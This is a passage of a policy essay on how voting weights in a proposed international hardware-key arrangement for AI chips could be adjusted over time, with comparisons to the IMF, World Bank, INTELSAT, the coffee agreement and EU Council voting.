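Founders have many ways to refuse, yet some still agree to give up votes. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that whether they do depends largely on how easily dissatisfied members can get what they want elsewhere. An organization with many competitors must adapt or lose business, while one without competitors can keep an outdated distribution of influence for a long time.

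How much organizations compete in a policy area depends on network effects, which make an organization more useful as more states take part, and barriers to entry, such as the money or expertise needed to set up a rival. Where both are high, a dissatisfied member has no alternative, so its threat to leave is not credible.

Comparing the IMF and the World Bank is a useful test of this argument. The same conference created them in 1944, they have nearly the same members, and both weight votes mainly by financial contributions. But the World Bank has many competitors, because a single government can finance roads and power plants abroad, and regional development banks do too. An alternative to the IMF would need enough money to rescue several large economies at once, and members from many regions so that they did not all need help at the same time.

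Lipscy finds that members' shares adjusted more readily to their changing economic weight at the World Bank than at the IMF. Japan, the clearest example, became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place at the IMF, tied with Germany, until the early 1990s.

The later behavior of the BRICS countries also fits the argument. Their development bank makes loans on its own, but their emergency fund, which is meant to help members short of foreign currency, lets a member draw only 30 percent of its allotment unless it also has an IMF program. So even the countries that most wanted an alternative to the IMF continued to rely on it.

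However, the World Bank and the IMF differ in more than their members' outside options. The Bank can increase its capital with three-quarters of the votes, so the United States cannot block an increase alone, while changing IMF quotas takes 85 percent. Bank members also pay in only a small part of their capital and promise the rest, which makes extra shares cheaper. Either difference could explain some of the Bank's flexibility. For many years the Bank also took IMF quotas into account when it allotted shares, so its decisions were not independent of the IMF's.

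Events since 2010 only modestly support Lipscy's argument. In 2010, World Bank members agreed to move 3.13 percentage points of the votes to developing and transition countries, and China's share rose from 2.8 to 4.4 percent. In 2018, they agreed to a capital increase designed to raise China's share to about 5.7 percent. Since the start of 2010, the Bank has therefore agreed to two shifts in China's favor and the IMF to one.

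But China now has about 6 percent of the votes at both the IMF and the World Bank. It helped found the New Development Bank and is the largest shareholder of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it has excellent outside options in development lending. If outside options determined voting shares, China's share should be clearly larger at the World Bank than at the IMF. Perhaps China uses its own banks instead of demanding a larger role in the World Bank. If so, a good alternative can reduce the pressure for reform, because the most dissatisfied member no longer cares as much.

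The World Bank also has a formula, which its members agreed on in 2016. It gives 80 percent of the weight to economic size and 20 percent to contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Members use it only as a guide when they review the distribution of shares every five years. The 2020 review led to no new transfer of votes. Another was due in 2025, and the developing countries in the G-24 were still calling for a "dynamic formula" in 2026. Competition may have helped to redistribute votes among the other members, but the United States, the largest founder, has kept more than 15 percent of the vote throughout, which is enough to block changes to the Bank's founding articles.

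### Who could credibly leave a chip key

By Lipscy's criteria, a chip key would resemble the IMF for most states. Advanced chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and depend on suppliers in several countries, so barriers to entry are very high. Network effects are also strong, because common rules reassure a state only if they also bind its rivals' chips. A state that imports all its chips could not easily replace the key or do without it.

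A few chip producers would have more leverage, because they could gradually leave by making chips without the mechanism. A producer's departure would damage the arrangement more than a lender's departure damages the World Bank, since companies elsewhere could use the producer's unrestricted chips. It would also give states without factories more leverage, because they could threaten to buy from that producer.

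Aarne and Petrie regard the slowness of leaving as an advantage because it would give the other members time to react. But it also weakens a dissatisfied member's bargaining position. If an agreement only requires members to prove what their chips are doing, they can stop complying at once. Under enforced rules, the chips a state already owns remain bound after it decides to leave, so the other members could more easily ignore it, at least until it had built enough new chips.

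That might not take long, because at recent growth rates most of a departing producer's computing power would soon come from new chips. The producer would have to make or buy all of them outside the arrangement, which only a state with a large industry could do.

China shows how hard it is to judge such a threat. Huawei still makes far less AI computing power than Nvidia and has relied on foreign parts. But Z.ai's reported gigawatt data center suggests Chinese developers can already run large sites without foreign processors.

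If the founders care mainly about who leads in AI, China would lose a lot by leaving, because it would fall further behind members who could still buy the best chips. If they want to prevent a certain kind of training anywhere in the world, China's total computing power matters more than its share of the world's. Suppose a forbidden training run needed 100,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 880,000 would be enough for eight such runs at once. The other members might then accept a large voting weight for China even though it makes a small fraction of the world's chips.

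Founders can affect how attractive these alternatives are. Export controls slow China's chip industry by denying it equipment, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips and the government a reason to pay for new factories. Selling China chips that carry the shared key would keep it more dependent on the arrangement. But it would also give China more computing power, and other members would have to trust the mechanism to keep working.

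Founders can also pressure states that consider an alternative. MercoPress links Colombia's decision about the BRICS bank to the influence of the United States, its major export market, although the Colombian government gave no reason. A chip importer that threatened to buy from a rival producer might face similar pressure from the founders.

States without factories also have some options. A bloc of smaller states that acted as one approver would be stronger if its members jointly controlled something the founders needed, such as materials or sites with cheap electricity. In their discussion of states that fall behind in AI, Aarne and Petrie observe that a state can still use its military and economic power to bargain early on. Its position would be weaker later. It makes sense for such a state to demand a rule for future reweighting while the founders still want its signature on the treaty,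 even if it gets few votes at first.

### The case for protecting founders

An arrangement without protection for founders might never begin. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states objected to the Security Council veto, and the great powers made clear there would be no Charter without it. The veto has since blocked many decisions, but without it the organization would have lacked some of the states most able to start a major war.

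Aarne and Petrie expect major states to make the same demand of a chip key, because they fear rules aimed at their own chips. They also consider a more radical argument for the veto, that if advanced AI could affect the survival of humanity, one might want its development to continue only with the consent of all major parties. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered chips used for research and development, while chips running existing AI systems could keep operating under basic rules. A disagreement among governments would then not shut down hospitals or power grids that relied on those systems.

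Protection can also make the arrangement more stable. A chip producer that can block a harmful rule has less reason to leave, so the other members may lose less by accepting its veto than by driving it out. This argument applies to F as much as to A, B or C, but it is weaker for a founder that no longer makes chips, because the others risk much less if that founder leaves.

A founder in that position may still need protection from abuse, because it would depend on imported chips whose rules it could not escape. But every state that never had a chip industry would depend on imports in the same way, and those states would not have a veto. The need for protection is therefore a reason to guarantee all members basic uses of the chips. The need to keep producers inside is a reason to give vetoes to the states that could leave. Neither need justifies letting B keep a veto permanently just because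 it was a founder.

A veto over the rules also differs from a veto over the distribution of votes. C needs the first to stop a rule aimed at its own data centers. The second lets C keep F's weight low even when nobody threatens C's interests. Founders will resist separating the two, because a coalition could first take away C's weight and then pass the rule C feared. If the treaty let C veto certain harmful rules regardless of its weight, C would have less to fear from a reweighting, though the others would have to agree on which rules were harmful enough to include.

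## Can the weights adjust without a new vote?

Every reweighting described so far needed a new agreement, and the states that stood to lose could often block it. The members of INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, avoided this by agreeing once on a rule. From 1973, that rule reset their shares every March based on their satellite bills.

### INTELSAT's fixed shares, 1964 to 1973

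INTELSAT built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. It started under a temporary treaty that governments signed in August 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61 percent, the United Kingdom 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic.

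These quotas did not follow later changes in traffic. When new members joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas together could not exceed 17 percent. Newcomers could therefore reduce the American share from 61 percent to no less than 83 percent of that, or 50.6 percent.

A simple majority decided most questions, so the United States could win them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. The other members had only 39 percent between them, so these decisions always needed the United States and some partners. For certain of these matters, the extra margin fell to 8.5 points if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not stop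 it if those three sided with the United States.

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The treaty obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which the members wanted in force by January 1, 1970. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink by then. Forethought reports that American negotiators regarded the promise of a new deal as a concession made in return for early control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The interim treaty had no expiry date, and it stayed in force until the new agreement replaced it in February 1973, three years late.

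### A new share every March

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent treaty, signed in 1971, which gave each member an investment share equal to its percentage of total use of the satellites. Governments, or telecommunications companies they had chosen, represented the members. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, represented the United States.

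The method of calculation is in INTELSAT's operating agreement, which comes after the *Provisions on Procedures Relating to Settlement of Disputes* in the treaty text. INTELSAT took the charges each member owed for the previous six months and divided them by the number of days on which the member had used the satellites, leaving out members with fewer than 90 such days. It set each member's share in proportion to the result, with a minimum of 0.05 percent. It recalculated the shares every March 1 and whenever a member joined or left. A member whose use had grown could ask to keep a smaller share, but only if other members were willing to take up the difference.

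Each change in the shares came with a payment. INTELSAT calculated the value of its satellites and other assets, minus depreciation and debts. Members whose shares had risen paid in, and members whose shares had fallen received money. For example, if the assets were worth $400 million, a member whose share dropped from 25 percent to 15 percent would receive $40 million. Members who paid in also earned a return on their investment. INTELSAT's cumulative rate of return from 1973 to 1991 was 15.9 percent, according to an OECD report on satellite communication.

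Votes on the board followed the shares, with some adjustments set out in JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the voting rules on the Japanese space agency's website. Use counted toward votes only if it was for international service or for domestic links across seas or similar barriers. No board member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the other members.

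A substantive decision could pass by either of two routes. It needed approval from at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or from all but three board members, however few votes they had. A member with 40 percent of the votes could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second. The founders of a chip key could adopt a similar rule that allows fewer holdouts. If A's weight rose to 32.5 percent, as in the earlier example, A could block every ordinary update alone. A second route that required approval from all holders but one would remove that veto.

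By 1996 COMSAT's share had fallen to 19 percent, still the largest of any member, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. The FCC, the US communications regulator, put it at about 20 percent in 2000, which was about a third of the original US share.

The formula was only part of the reason the United States lost voting power. The 1971 treaty ended the American majority, and the United States could have blocked it, because it needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, with two-thirds of the quotas, to take effect. INTELSAT had almost no rivals at the time, although members were already arguing over regional systems, so it is hard to attribute the American concession to competition, which Lipscy considers decisive in such cases. In 1964 the United States had promised a new treaty, and it kept that promise. After that, its share could fall further without its agreement.

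### Why it was easier with satellites

INTELSAT measured its members' use from the invoices it sent them. A member could not exaggerate its use without paying for it, or hide its use and still get service. INTELSAT therefore did not need indirect evidence, such as the satellite images of cooling units used to estimate a data center's computing power. The nearest equivalent for a chip key would be the registry of keyed chips described earlier.

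A member also had less reason to fight to keep a share it no longer used, because it got its money back. The chip founders have no common property to value, so if C paid B for ten percentage points of control over everyone's chips, it would only be buying votes.

INTELSAT's formula measured only the use of INTELSAT's own satellites, and a chip key's formula would have the same limitation. The shares stayed current even as the organization became less important. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, counts more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit in 2000, of which INTELSAT owned 19. The US Congress ordered INTELSAT's privatization that year, and private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005.

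With chips, this could be worse than a loss of business. If the founders based votes only on chips with the key, a state that began building data centers with other chips would lose votes just when the other members most needed to keep it in the arrangement.

### INTELSAT as a model for AI

Forethought, a research organization, proposes INTELSAT as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work. It draws mainly on INTELSAT's early years, when a few allies reached an agreement within two years of the American law that started the process. Weighted votes gave the United States control, though special majorities gave its allies some influence, and the members left the hardest questions for a later treaty. Forethought suggests that an AGI project could likewise have a few founders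 with full access to the technology and a larger group with less access.

Forethought does not claim that the world should have such a project, or that INTELSAT is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. The proposal also leaves open what the votes should be based on, so it offers little guidance on the annual adjustment that matters most here. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, again draws heavily on INTELSAT. Votes would follow equity, and the United States would hold 52 percent. These votes would not change with anyone's use of AI, so the design is closer to the INTELSAT of 1964 than to that of 1973.

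Forethought discusses several objections itself. AGI would have more important military uses than communications satellites, which would make the United States less willing to share it. Governments have played a smaller part in developing AI than in developing satellites. The United States also depends more on its allies this time, particularly on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position but could slow negotiations.

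The most serious objection to reweighting is that a country whose lead is growing may refuse to give up future influence, as Forethought concedes. The United States did give up future influence in 1964, but it expected to lose that influence anyway. Founder A might refuse if it expected to make and run a growing share of the world's chips, though it might also welcome a formula for its own reasons.

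*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a different model, in which companies develop AGI within a framework set by governments and sell shares to investors around the world. It argues that this would be more practical than a project modeled on INTELSAT, especially if AGI comes soon. Company shares change hands without a treaty, but they would give a foreign government a claim on profits rather than a signature that a chip checks before it runs new firmware.

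INTELSAT also had a different purpose from a chip key. Its members wanted to build something together, which a small group of allies could do. Forethought therefore favors a narrow membership, though it notes that including China could reduce the danger of a race or a war. A chip key is meant to restrain its members, so it is of limited use if the main rival stays outside.

### Votes that follow coffee and population

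The International Coffee Agreement of 2007, which took effect in 2011, also sets votes by formula. Exporting members share 1,000 votes, and importing members share another 1,000. Each member gets five basic votes, and the rest depend on its average volume of coffee exports or imports over the previous four calendar years. The members' council recalculates the distribution at the start of every coffee year, and no member may hold two-thirds or more of the votes on its side. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs 70 percent of the votes cast on each side.

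If production and compute were counted separately, the chip key's founders wouldn't have to agree on how to average them. States would have one set of votes as makers of chips and another as users, and an update would need 70 percent of both. This would give more states a veto. In the earlier example, B has 45 percent of production at the founding and A has 50 percent of compute, so each could block every update alone, which no state could do if the two measures were averaged.

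The coffee example shows that annual redistribution can become routine, but the votes matter less now because the members suspended their export quotas in 1989. The formula also lasts only as long as the treaty that contains it. Members adopted a new agreement in 2022 and extended the old one while they waited for governments to ratify the new one.

The European Union had a much harder time replacing negotiated votes with a rule. The Treaty of Nice, agreed in December 2000, gave Germany 29 votes and Poland 27 in the Council, where national ministers vote on laws, although Germany had more than twice as many people. Under the rule that replaced these weights, most laws need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures every year.

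Poland's share hardly changed, since it had just under 8 percent of both the votes and the population, but Germany's rose from about 8 percent to about 17. Poland and Spain, which each had 27 votes, resisted the change, and a summit failed over it in December 2003. The following year they won higher thresholds than the 50 percent of states and 60 percent of population first proposed.

After French and Dutch voters rejected the treaty that contained the new rule, Poland reopened the question in 2007. It wanted votes based on the square root of population, which would have narrowed Germany's advantage. It did not get them, but it won a delay. The new rule would start only in November 2014, and until the end of March 2017 any member could still demand a vote under the old weights. Poland also secured a provision that lets a group of states somewhat too small to block a law insist on further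 discussion. The other governments promised Poland a permanent advocate general, a senior legal adviser, at the EU's Court of Justice if the court asked for more advocates general.

The EU's old voting weights ended almost ten years after the deal of June 2007. The EU could tolerate the delay because population changes slowly. If AI computing power keeps growing at its current rate, almost none of the chips that counted at the start of such a transition would matter by its end.

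Officials at INTELSAT, the coffee organization and the EU counted the votes themselves, so a member that rejected its new weight could not keep voting with the old one. A chip key would be harder to rebalance because holders would have their shares on their own machines, and one that rejected a change might be able to keep using its old shares.

### What could be automatic in a chip key

The founders could still automate everything up to the last step. The following calendar is an illustration.

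- On December 31, the chip registry closes its count for the year.
- On February 1, a statistical office publishes the count and the new weights.
- By June 30, a tribunal settles any objections.
- On July 1, the holders reshare the key or sign a new list, depending on the design.

The treaty would have to define the calculation exactly enough that any government could repeat it and get the same result. It would have to specify how many years to average, how to treat missing data and how to round the weights to whole shares, since each of these choices can create or remove a veto.

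The founders could borrow from INTELSAT's arbitration rules for the tribunal, since those rules made it hard to stall. Each side named one arbitrator, and those two chose a third from a standing panel of eleven legal experts. If the side accused of a breach named nobody within 60 days, the panel's chairman named an arbitrator for it. If the two arbitrators could not agree on the third within 30 days, the chairman, if asked, had ten days to choose. If one party failed to present its case, the tribunal could rule for the other after satisfying itself that the other's case was sound. The decision was binding. Even so, a determined member could use up about 100 of the 150 days in the calendar above before the tribunal first met. It would be safer to let the calculated weights take effect on July 1 even if a dispute is pending, and correct any error the next year.

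The automatic part ends on July 1. Resharing then requires the old holders to compute new shares from their existing ones and send them out, which a formula can't do for them. If a government refuses to take part, a tribunal has no way to obtain its secret share.

A single founder can block the new weights under some designs but not others. Suppose the formula reduces B's share from 25 percent to 15, and B does not take part. In a group-key design with a signing quorum of 70 percent, the other four founders hold 75 percent and can reshare the key without B. Two founders refusing together could usually stop them. If the design instead uses a key list that takes 85 percent to change, B can block the change alone.

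If the treaty sets the weights by formula and schedules the resharing, a holder such as B that does nothing on July 1 breaks the treaty. By contrast, an IMF member that does not consent to new quotas breaks no rule, and the old quotas continue. Everyone can see B's breach, because each participant publishes values that the others use to check their new shares, and B's would be missing. The others could then respond as the treaty allows, for example by holding back chips or equipment. They would still have to be willing to do so, and B might be a state they cannot risk offending.

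The designers of a key list could also make scheduled changes easier to pass than other amendments, though this goes beyond the published flexHEG designs. The permanent start-up code could accept new weights signed by the tribunal and by holders with 70 percent of the voting weight, and require 85 percent for everything else. A chip cannot check how many chips a country has, but it can check that the list names the same holders as before and that nobody's weight has moved by more than, say, 2.5 points in a year. With that limit, if a coalition captured the tribunal, B would lose its weight slowly enough to notice and react. But the tribunal would become a target for pressure, since its signature would lower the threshold by 15 percentage points.

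### Letting the weights expire

A deadline might work where a duty does not, and the flexHEG design includes one. Each firmware version has its own lifetime, measured by a clock on the device, and the device locks down if no new version approved by the approvers arrives in time. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month for the first versions, so that the makers can correct mistakes quickly, and longer ones as the firmware becomes stable. The lifetimes could become shorter again if AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

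The founders could also make the weights expire. On a key-list chip, the list of weights would include an end date. A group-key chip stores no weights, so the public key would have to expire, and the holders would have to create a new key for every chip.

The effect of such a deadline depends on what happens when the holders miss it. In the example of changing production and compute, the formula moves A's share from 30 to 32.5 percent, B's from 25 to 15, C's from 20 to 30 and D's from 15 to 12.5, and leaves E's at 10. The table compares four possible defaults.

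| If the holders miss the deadline | Who gains compared with the new formula weights |
|---|---|
| The old weights continue | B and D |
| The formula weights take effect | Nobody |
| All five have 20 percent | B, D and E |
| The chips lock down | Nobody directly, but the holder that depends least on the chips can hold out longest |

The first default, which the IMF uses, rewards delay. The third would give small holders a reason to let talks fail. It would also require unanimity for every amendment, because any four founders would have only 80 percent of the votes, less than an amendment needs.

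A lockdown would hurt A more than B at first. In the example, A runs 45 percent of the group's compute after five years and B runs 5 percent. Suppose the group has 38 million H100-equivalents and each earns $2 an hour, an invented price. A lockdown would then cost about $1.8 billion a day in lost computing, including about $820 million for A and $90 million for B. The companies and public services that relied on those chips might lose far more. Customers might also stop buying B's chips, but in the first days B could wait more comfortably than A. The deadline would therefore strengthen the negotiating position of B, the founder whose weight is supposed to fall.

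The danger would be greater if, as Aarne and Petrie warn, an approver had secretly freed its own chips, because its refusal would then stop only its rivals' chips. Letting a majority of approvers extend the current version, as they propose, makes a lockdown unlikely, but it would again let states block changes to the weights. If the five founders had one vote each, B and D, which both lose weight under the formula, would need only E's vote to keep extending the old weights forever. The IMF's Executive Board has similarly used a simple majority to extend its deadlines for quota increases repeatedly.

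Aarne and Petrie also mention an argument for making extensions harder. A minority that can block an extension can demand a fairer division of the benefits or stricter safety rules. C could use this power to insist on the weight it is due, but D could also use it to keep the weight it is about to lose, because a rule cannot give the power only to states with a good claim.

A better solution would be to give the firmware and the weights separate deadlines. A majority could extend the firmware to keep the chips running, but extending the old weights would require the full amendment quorum. If the holders failed to agree on anything else, the formula weights would take effect. On a key-list chip, this would work without further signatures only if the chip already stored a signed new list when the old one expired. The holders would therefore have to agree on the next weights while the current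 ones were still valid.

### Two ways to reduce B's weight

B might accept a smaller weight more easily if the ten-point cut were gradual. The founders could reduce B's weight in four equal steps of 2.5 points, or close a quarter of the remaining gap to 15 percent each year, so that B's weight after *n* years would be 15 + 10 × 0.75ⁿ percent.

| Year | Equal steps: B's weight (%) | Can B block an amendment alone? | Quarter of the gap: B's weight (%) | Can B block an amendment alone? |
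|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | Yes | 25 | Yes |
| 1 | 22.5 | Yes | 22.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | Yes | 20.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 17.5 | Yes | 19.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 15 | No | 18.2 | Yes |

With equal steps, B loses its veto in the fourth year, when the other founders reach exactly 85 percent. With the other method, B's share approaches 15 percent but never reaches it, so B keeps its veto. If the founders used 100 whole shares, rounding would take B from 16 to 15 in the eleventh year and end its veto. If the formula's target for B were 14 percent instead of 15, B would lose its veto in the ninth year even without rounding.

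The founders can keep using the gradual method when the target moves, whereas equal steps would need a new schedule each time. If B's industry recovered and the formula gave it 20 percent again, the gradual method would start to raise its weight the next year.

Equal steps have a weakness in the last year. The first three steps reduce B's influence over ordinary updates but leave its veto over amendments intact, so B can safely cooperate. Before the fourth step, the others hold 82.5 percent. If changing the key list takes 85 percent, they need B's signature to end B's veto, and B could refuse after cooperating for three years.

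The founders could prevent this on key-list chips by signing all four lists at the beginning, each with its own starting date. Each chip's clock would then bring the lists into force in turn. B would sign once, when it received whatever the others had promised in return, and could not later withdraw its signature alone. This works only if the founders know all the weights in advance, so it would not work for weights that depend on next year's chip count.

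The founders would also have to check who gains power during the transition. If A's share rose from 30 to 32.5 percent in the same equal steps, it would reach 30.6 percent after the first year, and A could block every ordinary update from then on. B would not lose its veto over amendments until three years later. While both vetoes applied, the group would find it harder to make decisions than before or after the reform. The founders could avoid this by giving B's first points to C alone and holding A at 30 percent until the fourth year.
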